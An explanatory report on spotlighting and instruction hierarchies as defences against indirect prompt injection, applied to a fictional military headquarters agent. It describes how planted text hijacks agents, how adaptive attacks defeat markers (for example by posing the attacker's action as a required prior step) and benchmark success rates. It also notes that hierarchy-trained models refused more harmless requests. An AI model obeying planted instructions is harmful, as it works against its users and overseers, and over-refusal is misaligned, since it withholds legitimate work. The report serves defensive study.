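# Spotlighting and instruction hierarchies when the origin of military data is uncertain

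## What must an agent know about the text it reads?

Spotlighting and instruction hierarchies defend AI agents against hostile text. An agent here is a language model that reads inputs and acts through software tools, such as those for searching a database, sending a message or editing a file. Spotlighting alters untrusted text before the model reads it, so that the text's origin stays visible throughout. An instruction hierarchy ranks sources, so that the model can tell which instruction to follow when two conflict. Both defences require a person or program to identify beforehand where each piece of text came from. This is usually easy for an office assistant, since the user's words come from the keyboard and a stranger's come from a web page. It is often hard in a military headquarters, where orders and reports arrive over the same channels, enemies imitate friendly forces, and some of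 the most valuable text comes from the enemy.

### How a document comes to give orders

A harness is the software that assembles the model's inputs and carries out its actions. For each step, it joins everything the model needs into a single text, the context, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and whatever the last tool returned. The model continues that text. If the continuation contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a study with recommendations for the Australian Army, lists the actions an agent can take this way: write and run code, call another program's interface, operate a computer by clicking and typing, or send messages to people.

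The harness fetches the web page or opens the message, so it can record where the text came from. The model receives only the text and any labels the harness adds.

Aliya Sternstein, writing in Defense News, described a security researcher's harmless demonstration against ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in assistant. A user asked the assistant to analyse a Google Docs file about horses. The file also contained hidden instructions, and the assistant replied, "Trust No AI." The attack didn't require breaking into the browser or stealing a password, because the file's text entered the model's context along with the user's request. The model then followed the hidden instructions instead of the request. If the assistant had been able to delete records or forward mail, the same method could have triggered those actions.

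In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent will read so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. This works because a language model has no separate input for commands. In a programming language, as Freestone points out, the line between instructions and data is absolutely clear, whereas a language model takes in instructions, data, questions and gibberish together and generates text in response to all of it. The attacker therefore needs no access to the conversation between user and agent and, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), only has to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as an email, a document or a database record.

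*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) between 0.5% and 8.5%. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which an outside attacker usually cannot, but they had to hide the attack as well as make it work. Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that reads all day. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 0.5%, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. An armed force cannot count on stronger models to solve this problem. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that put 19 models through 41,824 attack runs, found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust, and that models seldom refused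 the planted instructions openly.

### A fictional headquarters

The horse file should not have been able to direct the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as a problem of authority, in which text steers the agent although its source has no legitimate right to direct the system. With one user, one agent and one outside document, it is clear who has that right.

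At the headquarters of a hypothetical coalition brigade, a planning agent reads five kinds of input: orders from the division above the brigade, an ally's track feed (a running list of the positions and identities of vehicles and aircraft), translated intercepts of enemy radio traffic, captions that another model writes for drone video, and an internal library of standing procedures. The agent can search all of these, draft orders, move symbols on the shared map and send routine requests to other staff sections. An officer must approve any order before it leaves the headquarters.

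Suppose an agent's context holds two short texts. In the first, the division orders the brigade to cross the river at the northern bridge by noon. In the second, which was intercepted, an enemy colonel orders his battalion to leave the northern bridge and dig in at the ford. Both texts are phrased as orders and both may be genuine, but the agent should carry out the first and plan around the second. If it treats the intercept as an instruction, it may start drafting the brigade's own move to the ford. If it discards the intercept as hostile text, it loses the most useful fact it has received.

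The word "trusted" is of little help here, because it runs together three properties.

*Provenance* is where a piece of text came from and what happened to it before the agent read it. For the intercept, a receiver picked up a voice on a frequency, and the speech was then transcribed, translated and entered in a database. Errors or tampering could have changed it at any of these steps.

*Authority* is the right of a source to give this agent this instruction at this time. For example, the division's commander can order the brigade across the river but may have no right to change which tools the agent can use. An order that was binding at dawn may no longer be binding at ten o'clock because a later one has replaced it. An allied liaison officer may be entitled to ask for a bridge but not to demand one.

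*Reliability* is how likely a source's statements are to be true.

The intercept may score well on the first property and the third, since the receiver really did pick up that colonel and he really is moving his battalion. It still has no authority over the agent. The division's order is the reverse case if the staff who wrote it believed, wrongly, that the northern bridge could bear tanks. The order keeps its authority. It does not thereby become evidence about the bridge, and a good staff officer would report the problem rather than quietly ignore the order or quietly believe it. The agent's five inputs differ on all three counts:

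| Input | What the harness can usually record about provenance | Authority over the agent | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from division | The account and network that delivered the message | Yes, within the commander's remit and until a later order | A mistaken belief, a mistyped grid reference |
| Ally's track feed | The ally's gateway, seldom the sensor behind each track | None | A faulty sensor, an intruder in the ally's network |
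| Translated intercepts | Frequency, time and translation software; the speaker is often a guess | None, whatever the grammar | Enemy deception, a bad translation |
| Drone captions | The drone and the model that wrote the caption | None | A misread image |
| Standing procedures | The file and its last editor | Yes, through whoever approved the procedure | An outdated text, an unauthorised change |

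A single message can also mix these cases. For example, the division might attach the colonel's intercepted words to its own order as an annex. The order and annex then share a sender, a network and perhaps a signature, but the agent may take instructions only from the order. A harness that attaches one label to each message would mislabel either the order or the annex.

An agent can get all three properties right and still misunderstand the text. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, where the recipients of a vague order misread it, leading to disaster. The order was genuine, and no enemy had tampered with it. Armies guard against this risk with fixed formats for orders and with readback, in which the recipient repeats a message to its sender. They also face the older threat of an adversary who feeds false commands into a radio network, which Freestone compares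 with malicious prompts. Neither spotlighting nor an instruction hierarchy would clarify a vague order from a rightful commander, because both defences deal with who is speaking.

### What armed forces use today

The fictional agent is more ambitious than anything the US armed forces have described in detail, but they are moving in a similar direction. In June 2026 the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department said that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. The agents will also help recommend courses of action, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes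 the aim as embedding agents in command systems such as the Maven Smart System.

Much of this work runs on Maven, a platform developed by Palantir. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists its inputs as intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds, and cites officials who put its volume at about six million pages of text a day. A Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that more than 100,000 personnel use it. The inputs Terrill lists look similar to the fictional brigade's, but Terrill does not specify which feeds a language model reads and which go to other software.

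US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, provides a more specific account. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), its chief data and AI officer describes tools that specialists built on the operations floor during the war with Iran. According to The Vanguard USA's retelling of the interview, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, one tool collected incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect access, bases and overflight. About half of the 33 tools remain in use. All of this comes from one official, and The Vanguard USA found no second report of the count. Still, the cable tool is a clear example of military software reading text from outside the command that owns it.

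Some other tools read material closer to the brigade's library of procedures. The Army's chatbot for recruiters draws on a curated set of approved processes and guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. When US Space Command tested AI tools for drafting a campaign order in November 2025, staff first collected doctrine, manuals and procedural documents for the tools to use and afterwards checked the output, as Oxford (2026) reported in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for commercial models, draws on a much wider range of text. It had 1.5 million users by the time Nichols (2026) wrote *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. By default, it checks answers against cached Google search results, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, and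 some service members feared this could corrupt its data. Anyone can publish a web page, so these search results are the input closest to the horse file.

Some of the text that agents read may also come from other agents. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built a "Spot Report Agent" that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Reports are the kind of text a planning agent would read. Freestone describes research on "prompt infection", in which a malicious prompt copies itself from one connected agent to the next. No public account describes this happening in a military system, but the possibility is a reason to count earlier agents as part of a text's provenance.

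None of these accounts describes an agent that takes in translated intercepts, an ally's tracks or orders from a higher headquarters. The closest real counterpart to the fictional planner is probably Thunderforge, a planning project by Scale AI. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), the company's own account, describes much of the project in the future tense, saying that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight and test possible plans. Freestone reports that Palantir supplied Ukrainian forces with a mobile app in which soldiers type questions and receive information that a language model has selected.

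In most of these descriptions, people still make the final decision. Army Cyber Command's commander said that all agents' work currently has a human in the loop, while a governance board considers which tasks agents might do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Human approval limits what a planted instruction can do directly, but it protects less against one that changes which options the officer sees or which cable the summary omits. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), Transcom's commander, Gen. Randall Reed, gave a similar warning that adversaries who manipulate algorithms could lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". Oversight of the agents may also be limited. One defence intelligence security official, whose colleagues across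 the department are building their own agents, conceded that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

### The missing military test

There appears to be no public test of spotlighting or of an instruction hierarchy on military traffic, though armed forces may have run such tests and classified the results. The published measurements come from civilian work. *CommandSans* (2025) describes AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, as having 97 tasks, such as managing an email client, using an e-banking site or booking travel, and 629 security test cases. In tasks like these, the experimenter knows which text is hostile because the experimenter put it there.

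Military writing on the subject has so far offered scenarios rather than measurements. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) considers models that allied nations train jointly by exchanging model updates instead of raw data. It describes how a hostile participant might extract secrets or spread false information, and proposes wargames between attacking and defending models under expert supervision, but reports no experiment.

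The closest thing to a test of the brigade's problem comes from civilian network operations, where engineers' agents read trouble tickets, logs and written procedures. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can refrain from running operational tools when the only authorisation for doing so appears inside untrusted text. A ticket stating that a manager has approved a change resembles a message stating that the division has approved a fire mission, because in both the claim of authority arrives in the same text as the request. This resemblance is a reason to expect similar failures in a headquarters, but that remains an inference, because the benchmark's ticket is untrusted by design, whereas the brigade's agent may be reading a real order.

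## How does spotlighting mark untrusted text, and how well does it hold?

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft introduced spotlighting in March 2024 in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The harness transforms untrusted text before adding it to the context, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) describes the transformation and forbids the model to obey anything written in that form.

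### Three ways to mark a line

Suppose a patrol report contains the harmless line "Two trucks at the ford." The model would receive it in one of these forms:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `Two trucks at the ford.` |
| Delimiting | `<<Two trucks at the ford.>>` |
| Datamarking | `Two^trucks^at^the^ford.` |
| Encoding (base64) | `VHdvIHRydWNrcyBhdCB0aGUgZm9yZC4=` |

Delimiting puts one symbol before the untrusted text and another after it. An attacker who knows the symbols can write the closing one into the middle of a message, so everything after it appears to be outside the untrusted block. Hines and colleagues include delimiting for comparison and advise against using it.

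Datamarking repeats a marker throughout the text, so that each part of a long document is marked. The simplest version replaces every space with the marker, but an attack written without spaces would pass through unmarked. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend placing the markers at random points between tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model divides text into. The marker should be a character that the text wouldn't otherwise contain. They suggest one that Unicode reserves for private use, since the harness can safely strip it from incoming text before adding the markers.

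Encoding rewrites the whole text in another alphabet or code, which a capable model can read without a separate decoding program. An attacker could exploit some codes. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along, so applying it twice restores the original. If an attacker submitted a command already written in ROT13, the harness would turn it back into plain English. Hines and colleagues prefer codes such as base64, which they call a one-way transformation. The term is loose, because anyone can decode base64, but encoding ordinary text in base64 doesn't produce a readable command. Encoding also suits material such as computer code, where inserted markers may not work well. The same may be true of military reports laid out in columns, though this is an inference.

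### Guessing the marker

Hines and colleagues assume that an attacker has read the system prompt and knows how the defence works. A fixed marker would then offer little protection, so they propose that the harness draw a new one each time it calls the model. If the marker has *k* characters, each drawn at random from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N^k*.

An attacker has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of guessing a one-character marker chosen at random from 32 punctuation marks. With five characters, the chance is 1 in 32^5, or about 1 in 34 million. A failed guess wouldn't help with the next one, because the harness would already have changed the marker. An attacker who made a million attempts would have about a 3% chance of ever guessing correctly.

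This calculation covers only forgery, in which an attacker imitates the marks to make hostile text look like part of the system prompt. Most of the damage in later tests seems to have come from text that stayed fully marked but that the model obeyed anyway.

### The 2024 test

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents containing attacks that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. They tested the documents on three OpenAI models that are now several generations old: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. If the model produced a proper summary and mentioned the keyword in passing, the attack had failed.

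Without a defence, about half the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents. Telling the model in the system prompt to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the success rate roughly in half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. The same model was more vulnerable when it answered questions about a document, with success rates of 8.0% under datamarking and 1.8% under encoding.

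Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered them severely because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended datamarking as a minimum and encoding only for the most capable models.

The keyword made the attacks easy to score, but unlike most attacks an enemy would want to make. The test involved no tool calls, so the attacks didn't have to make an agent choose a particular action and fill in the right details. They also asked for something plainly unrelated to the user's request, whereas a careful attacker would make the two requests look alike. Subtle damage didn't count. If a planted text had caused the fictional brigade's agent to leave one ford out of a summary of intercepts, the attack would have been scored as a failure because the reply would still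 have been a summary.

The tests also used the same attacks against every defence. Hines and colleagues recognised this problem when they tested another defence, showing the model a few examples of attacks and correct replies. This cut the attack success rate below 5%, but they distrusted the result because their examples and test attacks both reflected what people knew about attacks at the time. They expected spotlighting to generalise better because it addresses how models receive text and doesn't depend on particular attacks, but later tests have not supported this.

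Hines and colleagues did not claim to understand why spotlighting works, but they compared it with an episode in the history of the telephone. Early networks carried voices and control signals on the same line, and the two sometimes interfered. Engineers then moved the control tones to frequencies that speech doesn't use, which stopped conversations from setting off the switches by accident. "Phone phreaks" still produced the tones on purpose to make free long-distance calls. Later systems sent the control signals over a separate channel. Hines and colleagues likened spotlighting to the separate frequencies, which reduce interference but aren't secure against a deliberate attack. They saw no straightforward way to give existing language models a separate channel for commands.

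Hines and colleagues point out that a model may act on instructions meant for a human reader even when there is no attacker. This matters for the brigade because the enemy colonel who orders his battalion to the ford is addressing his own officers and may not know that the agent exists. Spotlighting may be most useful in cases like this, where nobody is trying to get past the marks, although this too is an inference from civilian work.

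### What the marks do to words

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting on Google's models by inserting a special token after every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. They varied the settings and found that the method works mainly by interrupting tokenisation. A model usually reads a common word as a single token, but a marker in the middle splits the word into fragments. The model is then less likely to treat the passage as an instruction, though it can still summarise it.

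Hines and colleagues intended the marks to show the model where a text came from. Shi and colleagues think much of the protection comes instead from making commands harder to recognise. They therefore expected the defence to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word and stays intact when a marker is placed beside it. An armed force whose agent reads untranslated Chinese intercepts has good reason to test this before relying on results from English email.

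Breaking up the text can also stop the model from replying. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting cut the success of one kind of attack from 97.6% to 3%, but the model gave an empty reply in 67.8% of cases. Ordinary emails didn't produce noticeably more empty replies, so Shi and colleagues considered this a minor concern that a default message to the user could fix. It could be more serious in a headquarters, where an enemy who only wanted the agent to overlook a report might succeed by putting an attack in it, even if the attack itself failed.

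Marking untrusted text takes a modest amount of extra computation. Shi and colleagues estimate that the markers roughly double the number of tokens in the untrusted part of a context, which typically adds 100 to 200 tokens. That estimate comes from tool use such as reading email, and the markers would add more tokens for an agent that reads long intelligence reports.

### Attackers who adapt

Shi and colleagues had developed those attacks against undefended models. They next used three automated methods to revise the wording of attacks based on how a defended Gemini 2.0 responded. The goal was to make the model disclose a user's passport number through a calendar entry. Attacks prepared without the defence had succeeded against the defended model at most 18%, 13% and 75% of the time for the three methods. Adapted attacks succeeded 82%, 65% and 82% of the time. With no defence, the figures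 were between 97% and 100%, so spotlighting still had some effect, but too little to rely on.

A simpler measure did much better in the same test. Shi and colleagues followed the email with a warning against revealing private information, placed immediately before the model's reply. The adapted attacks then succeeded at most 11% of the time. However, the warning named the specific harm being tested, so it wouldn't necessarily stop an attack with another aim. It would also be awkward in a product whose users sometimes want to share such information.

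Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same approach to 12 defences in October 2025. For spotlighting they used 80 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and travel tasks. One model proposed an attack, the defended agent read it, and another model scored the outcome from 1 to 10. The first model then revised the more promising attempts, with up to 800 tries per case. Nasr and colleagues summarise the result as a rise from as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The figures for individual models are less uniform:

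| Model | Fixed attacks, with spotlighting | Adaptive attacks, with spotlighting | Adaptive attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 75% |

The 1% belongs to Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama whose developers trained it to resist prompt injection. The fixed attacks succeeded against it only 5% of the time even without spotlighting, so little of its low figure is due to spotlighting. GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the other models, and spotlighting appears to have helped it. Nasr and colleagues believe that a longer search would raise the attack success rate against it too, but they didn't run one.

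Successful attacks often presented the attacker's action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. An attacker using this method does not need to forge a marker or escape from the marked block, because the model can recognise the text as part of the document and still accept its description of what the task requires.

Nasr and colleagues describe the spotlighting they tested as using delimiters, the form that Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the 99% figure does not measure datamarking. The Google test comes closer to measuring it because it inserted tokens throughout the text, and its adapted attacks reached 65% to 82%.

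Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest for human attackers, who produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting. On one pair of tasks, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with spotlighting. With Grok 4, the rate fell from 10.9% without a defence to 2.7% with spotlighting. The contestants differed widely in skill and didn't know which defence they faced, so these differences may be due as much to who took part as to spotlighting.

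The best public test of randomised datamarking is probably another contest, *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), in which 839 participants sent hostile emails to a simulated assistant. The harness enclosed the emails in delimiters with a random ending and replaced every space with a short random string. Contestants knew how the defence worked but not the exact delimiters, the situation the 1/*N^k* calculation describes. In the hardest scenario, the attack had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it out. Of the teams that tried this against GPT-4o-mini with spotlighting, 52.9% eventually succeeded. When the organisers combined spotlighting with three programs that detect attacks, the share fell to 16.6%.

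These figures are shares of teams, and each team could try as often as it liked. Fewer than 1% of all submissions in the main phase succeeded. Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. A hostile intelligence service that can send messages for months looks more like a team than a single submission, but it would receive less feedback than the contestants, who learned after each attempt which parts of the attack had worked.

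The contest also used Phi-3, a smaller model, and almost no attacks got through its spotlighting when the context was long. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't properly process the marked text. They regard the GPT-4o-mini results as more realistic because that model remained useful.

### Results from 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences, including spotlighting, on two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. These averages cover all the defences, so they don't show how well spotlighting did on its own. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 selected as vulnerable, so some of the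 increase may come from the choice of cases.

He and colleagues argue that the defences they tested all respond to features of the incoming text, which the attacker can rewrite, and that none checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. They trained models to make that check, and every adaptive attack method then succeeded less than 10% of the time. However, the models have four and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, so neither the failures nor the remedy will necessarily carry over to those systems.

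Newer models seem to resist hostile text better on their own. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks using techniques from their contest. Ninety succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2, although nobody refined the attacks after they failed. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't report using spotlighting in these runs, so it's unclear how much it would help a model that already rejects most attacks.

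### Choosing what to mark

In all of these tests, the untrusted text was identified before the harness marked it. Shi and colleagues state this condition when they describe email content as untrusted "by definition of data flow".

The brigade's harness could treat the database of intercepts in the same way. The network that carries the division's orders is harder to handle. If the harness marks everything on it, the system prompt forbids the agent to obey its own division. Leaving the network unmarked would let through forged orders, as well as intercepts attached to genuine orders as annexes, without any marking. Spotlighting might even make a forged order more convincing, since a prompt that forbids obedience to marked text implies that unmarked text is safe to obey. This last point is an inference, and none of the tests above measured the effect.

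This choice can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. Let *u* be the success rate of attacks in unmarked text, *v* the rate in marked text, and *m* the share of hostile messages that the harness fails to mark. The overall success rate is then *mu* + (1 − *m*)*v*. In the 2024 figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo, *u* is about 50% and *v* about 3%. If the harness misses one hostile message in ten, the overall rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 3% = 7.7%, more than double the rate with perfect labelling. Even if no attacks in marked text succeeded, the overall rate would be 5%.

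This assumes that hostile messages escape marking by chance. An enemy who learns which channel the harness leaves unmarked, and can write to it, will send every hostile message through it. Then *m* is 1 and the success rate returns to 50%, however good the mark is.

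## How do instruction hierarchies rank sources, and do models keep to the ranking?

Spotlighting marks the text that the model must not obey and leaves the rest unmarked. An instruction hierarchy can make finer distinctions because it can have several ranks. The model gets a text's rank from its role label, a tag such as "system", "user" or "tool" that the harness puts around the text. This defence assumes that a few ranks are enough for everyone who instructs the agent, and that the model goes by the label rather than by what the text sounds like.

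### How a model learns the ranking

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) blamed prompt injection on models that give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They compared such a model to an operating system that lets every program control the whole computer. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers proposed doing the same for text. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier outputs and tool results.

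A model should still follow a low-ranked instruction if it is "aligned" with higher-ranked ones. Suppose a developer has set up a model to sell cars. If a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the request is aligned with the developer's instructions and the model should comply. Telling it to sell a car for $1 is "misaligned". Wallace and colleagues also count unrelated requests, such as a question about fluid dynamics, as misaligned. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where it can and refuse only if it has no other way to proceed.

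The researchers trained models on both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different ranks and trained the target model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

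Wallace and colleagues used a simpler rule for tool results, assuming that every instruction in a web page or other tool result is misaligned. They trained an attacking model to plant instructions in search results, then trained the target model to answer as though the planted instructions were absent. Their definition of misalignment allows exceptions, since an instruction to click a link for a basketball score is useful to a user who wants the score. They described the blanket rule as part of their current version and listed it among the things to refine.

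The experiments compared two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one trained on the hierarchy and one not. The trained copy did better on all the main security tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of its training, including instructions planted in the results of tools other than a browser. Describing the ranking in the system message instead worked much less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to probe the boundary between attacks and legitimate questions. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would probably still work.

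### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition has five levels of authority and a sixth category with no authority. The last column of the table below applies all six to the fictional brigade.

| Level | Source | Equivalent in the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | The company that made the model |
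| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group of users | The same company |
| Developer | The customer who builds an application | The contractor or unit that built the agent |
| User | The person using the application | The officer at the keyboard |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context can override | The company again |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's earlier messages, quoted text, images and audio | All five of the agent's inputs, if it fetches them with tools |

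The brigade's agent reads orders from division through a tool, so under these rules those orders have no more authority than the enemy colonel's intercepted words. The division commander also ranks below the company that made the model, at least if the same rules apply to the brigade as to the public.

The bottom row has changed since the first edition. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, that edition ranked the platform first, followed by the developer, the user and then tools. Even then, models had to treat instructions in tool results as information. The 2025 edition removes tools from the ranking, but a higher-ranked instruction can delegate authority to a text that would otherwise have none. For example, a developer could tell the brigade's agent to obey whatever arrives in the folder for division orders, and anyone able to write to that folder could then instruct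 the agent.

The role labels are less precise than their names suggest. OpenAI uses the user role for what end users type, but also as "a catch-all" for other data that the model needs. Wallace and colleagues advised developers of summarising tools to put the third party's document in the user message and the task in the system message. Text with a user label may therefore have been written by the user, or the harness may have put it there for lack of a more suitable role. The harness assigns the label, and the model has no independent way to check it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec.

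Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment than on fixed rules, but it still distinguishes the parties that its model Claude works for, which it calls principals. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Documents, search results, tool outputs and other AI agents are not principals, so the two companies start from much the same default on this point. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters, including tool integrations.

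### A headquarters has more than one user

Both companies' rankings suit a product with one developer and one user at a time. A brigade has many people who may instruct the agent, and their instructions can conflict.

Suppose at ten o'clock the division orders the brigade across the northern bridge. At half past ten, the brigade's engineer closes the bridge to all vehicles because of a cracked support. At eleven, a clerk in the supply section asks the agent to route fuel trucks over it. If the harness labels all three messages as "user", they have the same rank. Under OpenAI's rule, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level if the two contradict, so the clerk's request would override the engineer's closure.

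More levels would fix that particular mistake, but developers have little experience training models to use them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found no published training method for more than three or four levels, and proposed one for five.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing models can follow a longer ranking when it is spelled out for them. Its benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, attaches a number to each instruction and tells the model to follow the one with the lower number when instructions conflict. It contains 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model must solve a short programming problem and is given 12 style rules with up to 12 ranks. One rule might require two spaces of indentation and another four. On average, the model should follow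 six of the rules and disregard the rest. The remaining 426 tasks adapt instructions for 46 real-world agents and use up to seven ranks.

None of the instructions pretends to be something else, so the benchmark tests whether models can apply a ranking when nobody is trying to deceive them. The best of 13 models passed 42.7% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran ten of the models with a different notation, in which each instruction has a score and the highest score wins. These are the results for six of them:

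| Model | Tasks passed, lowest number wins | Tasks passed, highest score wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 14.7% | 22.5% |

The two notations express the same order, so a model that understood the ranking should have performed about equally well with both. On the programming tasks alone, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0 when the notation changed. In another test, the researchers shifted each priority score by up to three without changing the order. For five of six models, at least 8% of the tasks went from pass to fail or the reverse. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

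The pass rates understate how well the models handle individual conflicts, because a single broken rule fails the whole task. A model that followed each of six winning rules 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 0.9^6, or about 53%, of the tasks. Errors in the benchmark may also make a perfect score impossible, though Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least about 80% is attainable. Strict scoring can still be reasonable for a headquarters, because an order that sends the right battalion at the right time to the wrong bridge is a bad order.

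Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with GPT-5's score of more than 99% on OpenAI's tests with two ranks. The comparison is loose, since the tests differ in much more than the number of ranks. Zhang and colleagues also compared versions of the programming tasks with six, eight and 12 ranks, keeping the number of winning rules the same. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points from the easiest version to the hardest. But the easiest version had no conflicts, so the drop could be due to the extra ranks, the need to resolve conflicts, or both.

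More time to reason can help a model a great deal. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the programming tasks with reasoning switched off and 60.9% with it set to high. This suggests that models can work out a long ranking when they reason step by step, and that military staff shouldn't turn the reasoning down to save time.

Military authority is also harder to rank than a set of style rules. If the division ranks first, the engineer second and the clerk third, the clerk can no longer reopen the bridge. But the division's earlier order overrides the engineer's closure, so the agent plans to send tanks over a bridge with a cracked support. The engineer should have the final say on how much weight the bridge can bear, and the division on where the brigade goes.

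ManyIH-Bench at least allows for this, because it assigns ranks to instructions rather than to people. One message can contain several ranks, which would also let a harness rank an order separately from the intercepts in its annex. Zhang and colleagues assume that a trusted party has already chosen the ranks, perhaps through rules in the harness, and warn that an attacker could tag a malicious instruction with a high rank. In the brigade, the harness would have to determine what each instruction is about before it could tell whether the sender had the right to give it.

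### Labels and the sound of a text

A correct label helps only if it changes how the model treats the text. Earlier experiments showed models obeying low-ranked instructions, but could not show whether the models had mistaken the source or had recognised it and obeyed anyway. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside the models to find out which was the case.

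As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict something about the text from those numbers. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for a probe meant to detect role labels, because text labelled "user" usually sounds like a user. The probe might learn to detect the style instead of the label.

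Ye and colleagues therefore took passages of ordinary web text that contained no instructions. They wrapped each passage in five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool and chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes for itself before it answers. The words were identical under all five labels, so the probe could learn only what the label did to the hidden state. For a token *t* with hidden state *h_t*, the probe estimates

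Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h_t*),

the probability that the model represents the token as user text. It gives similar readings for the other four roles.

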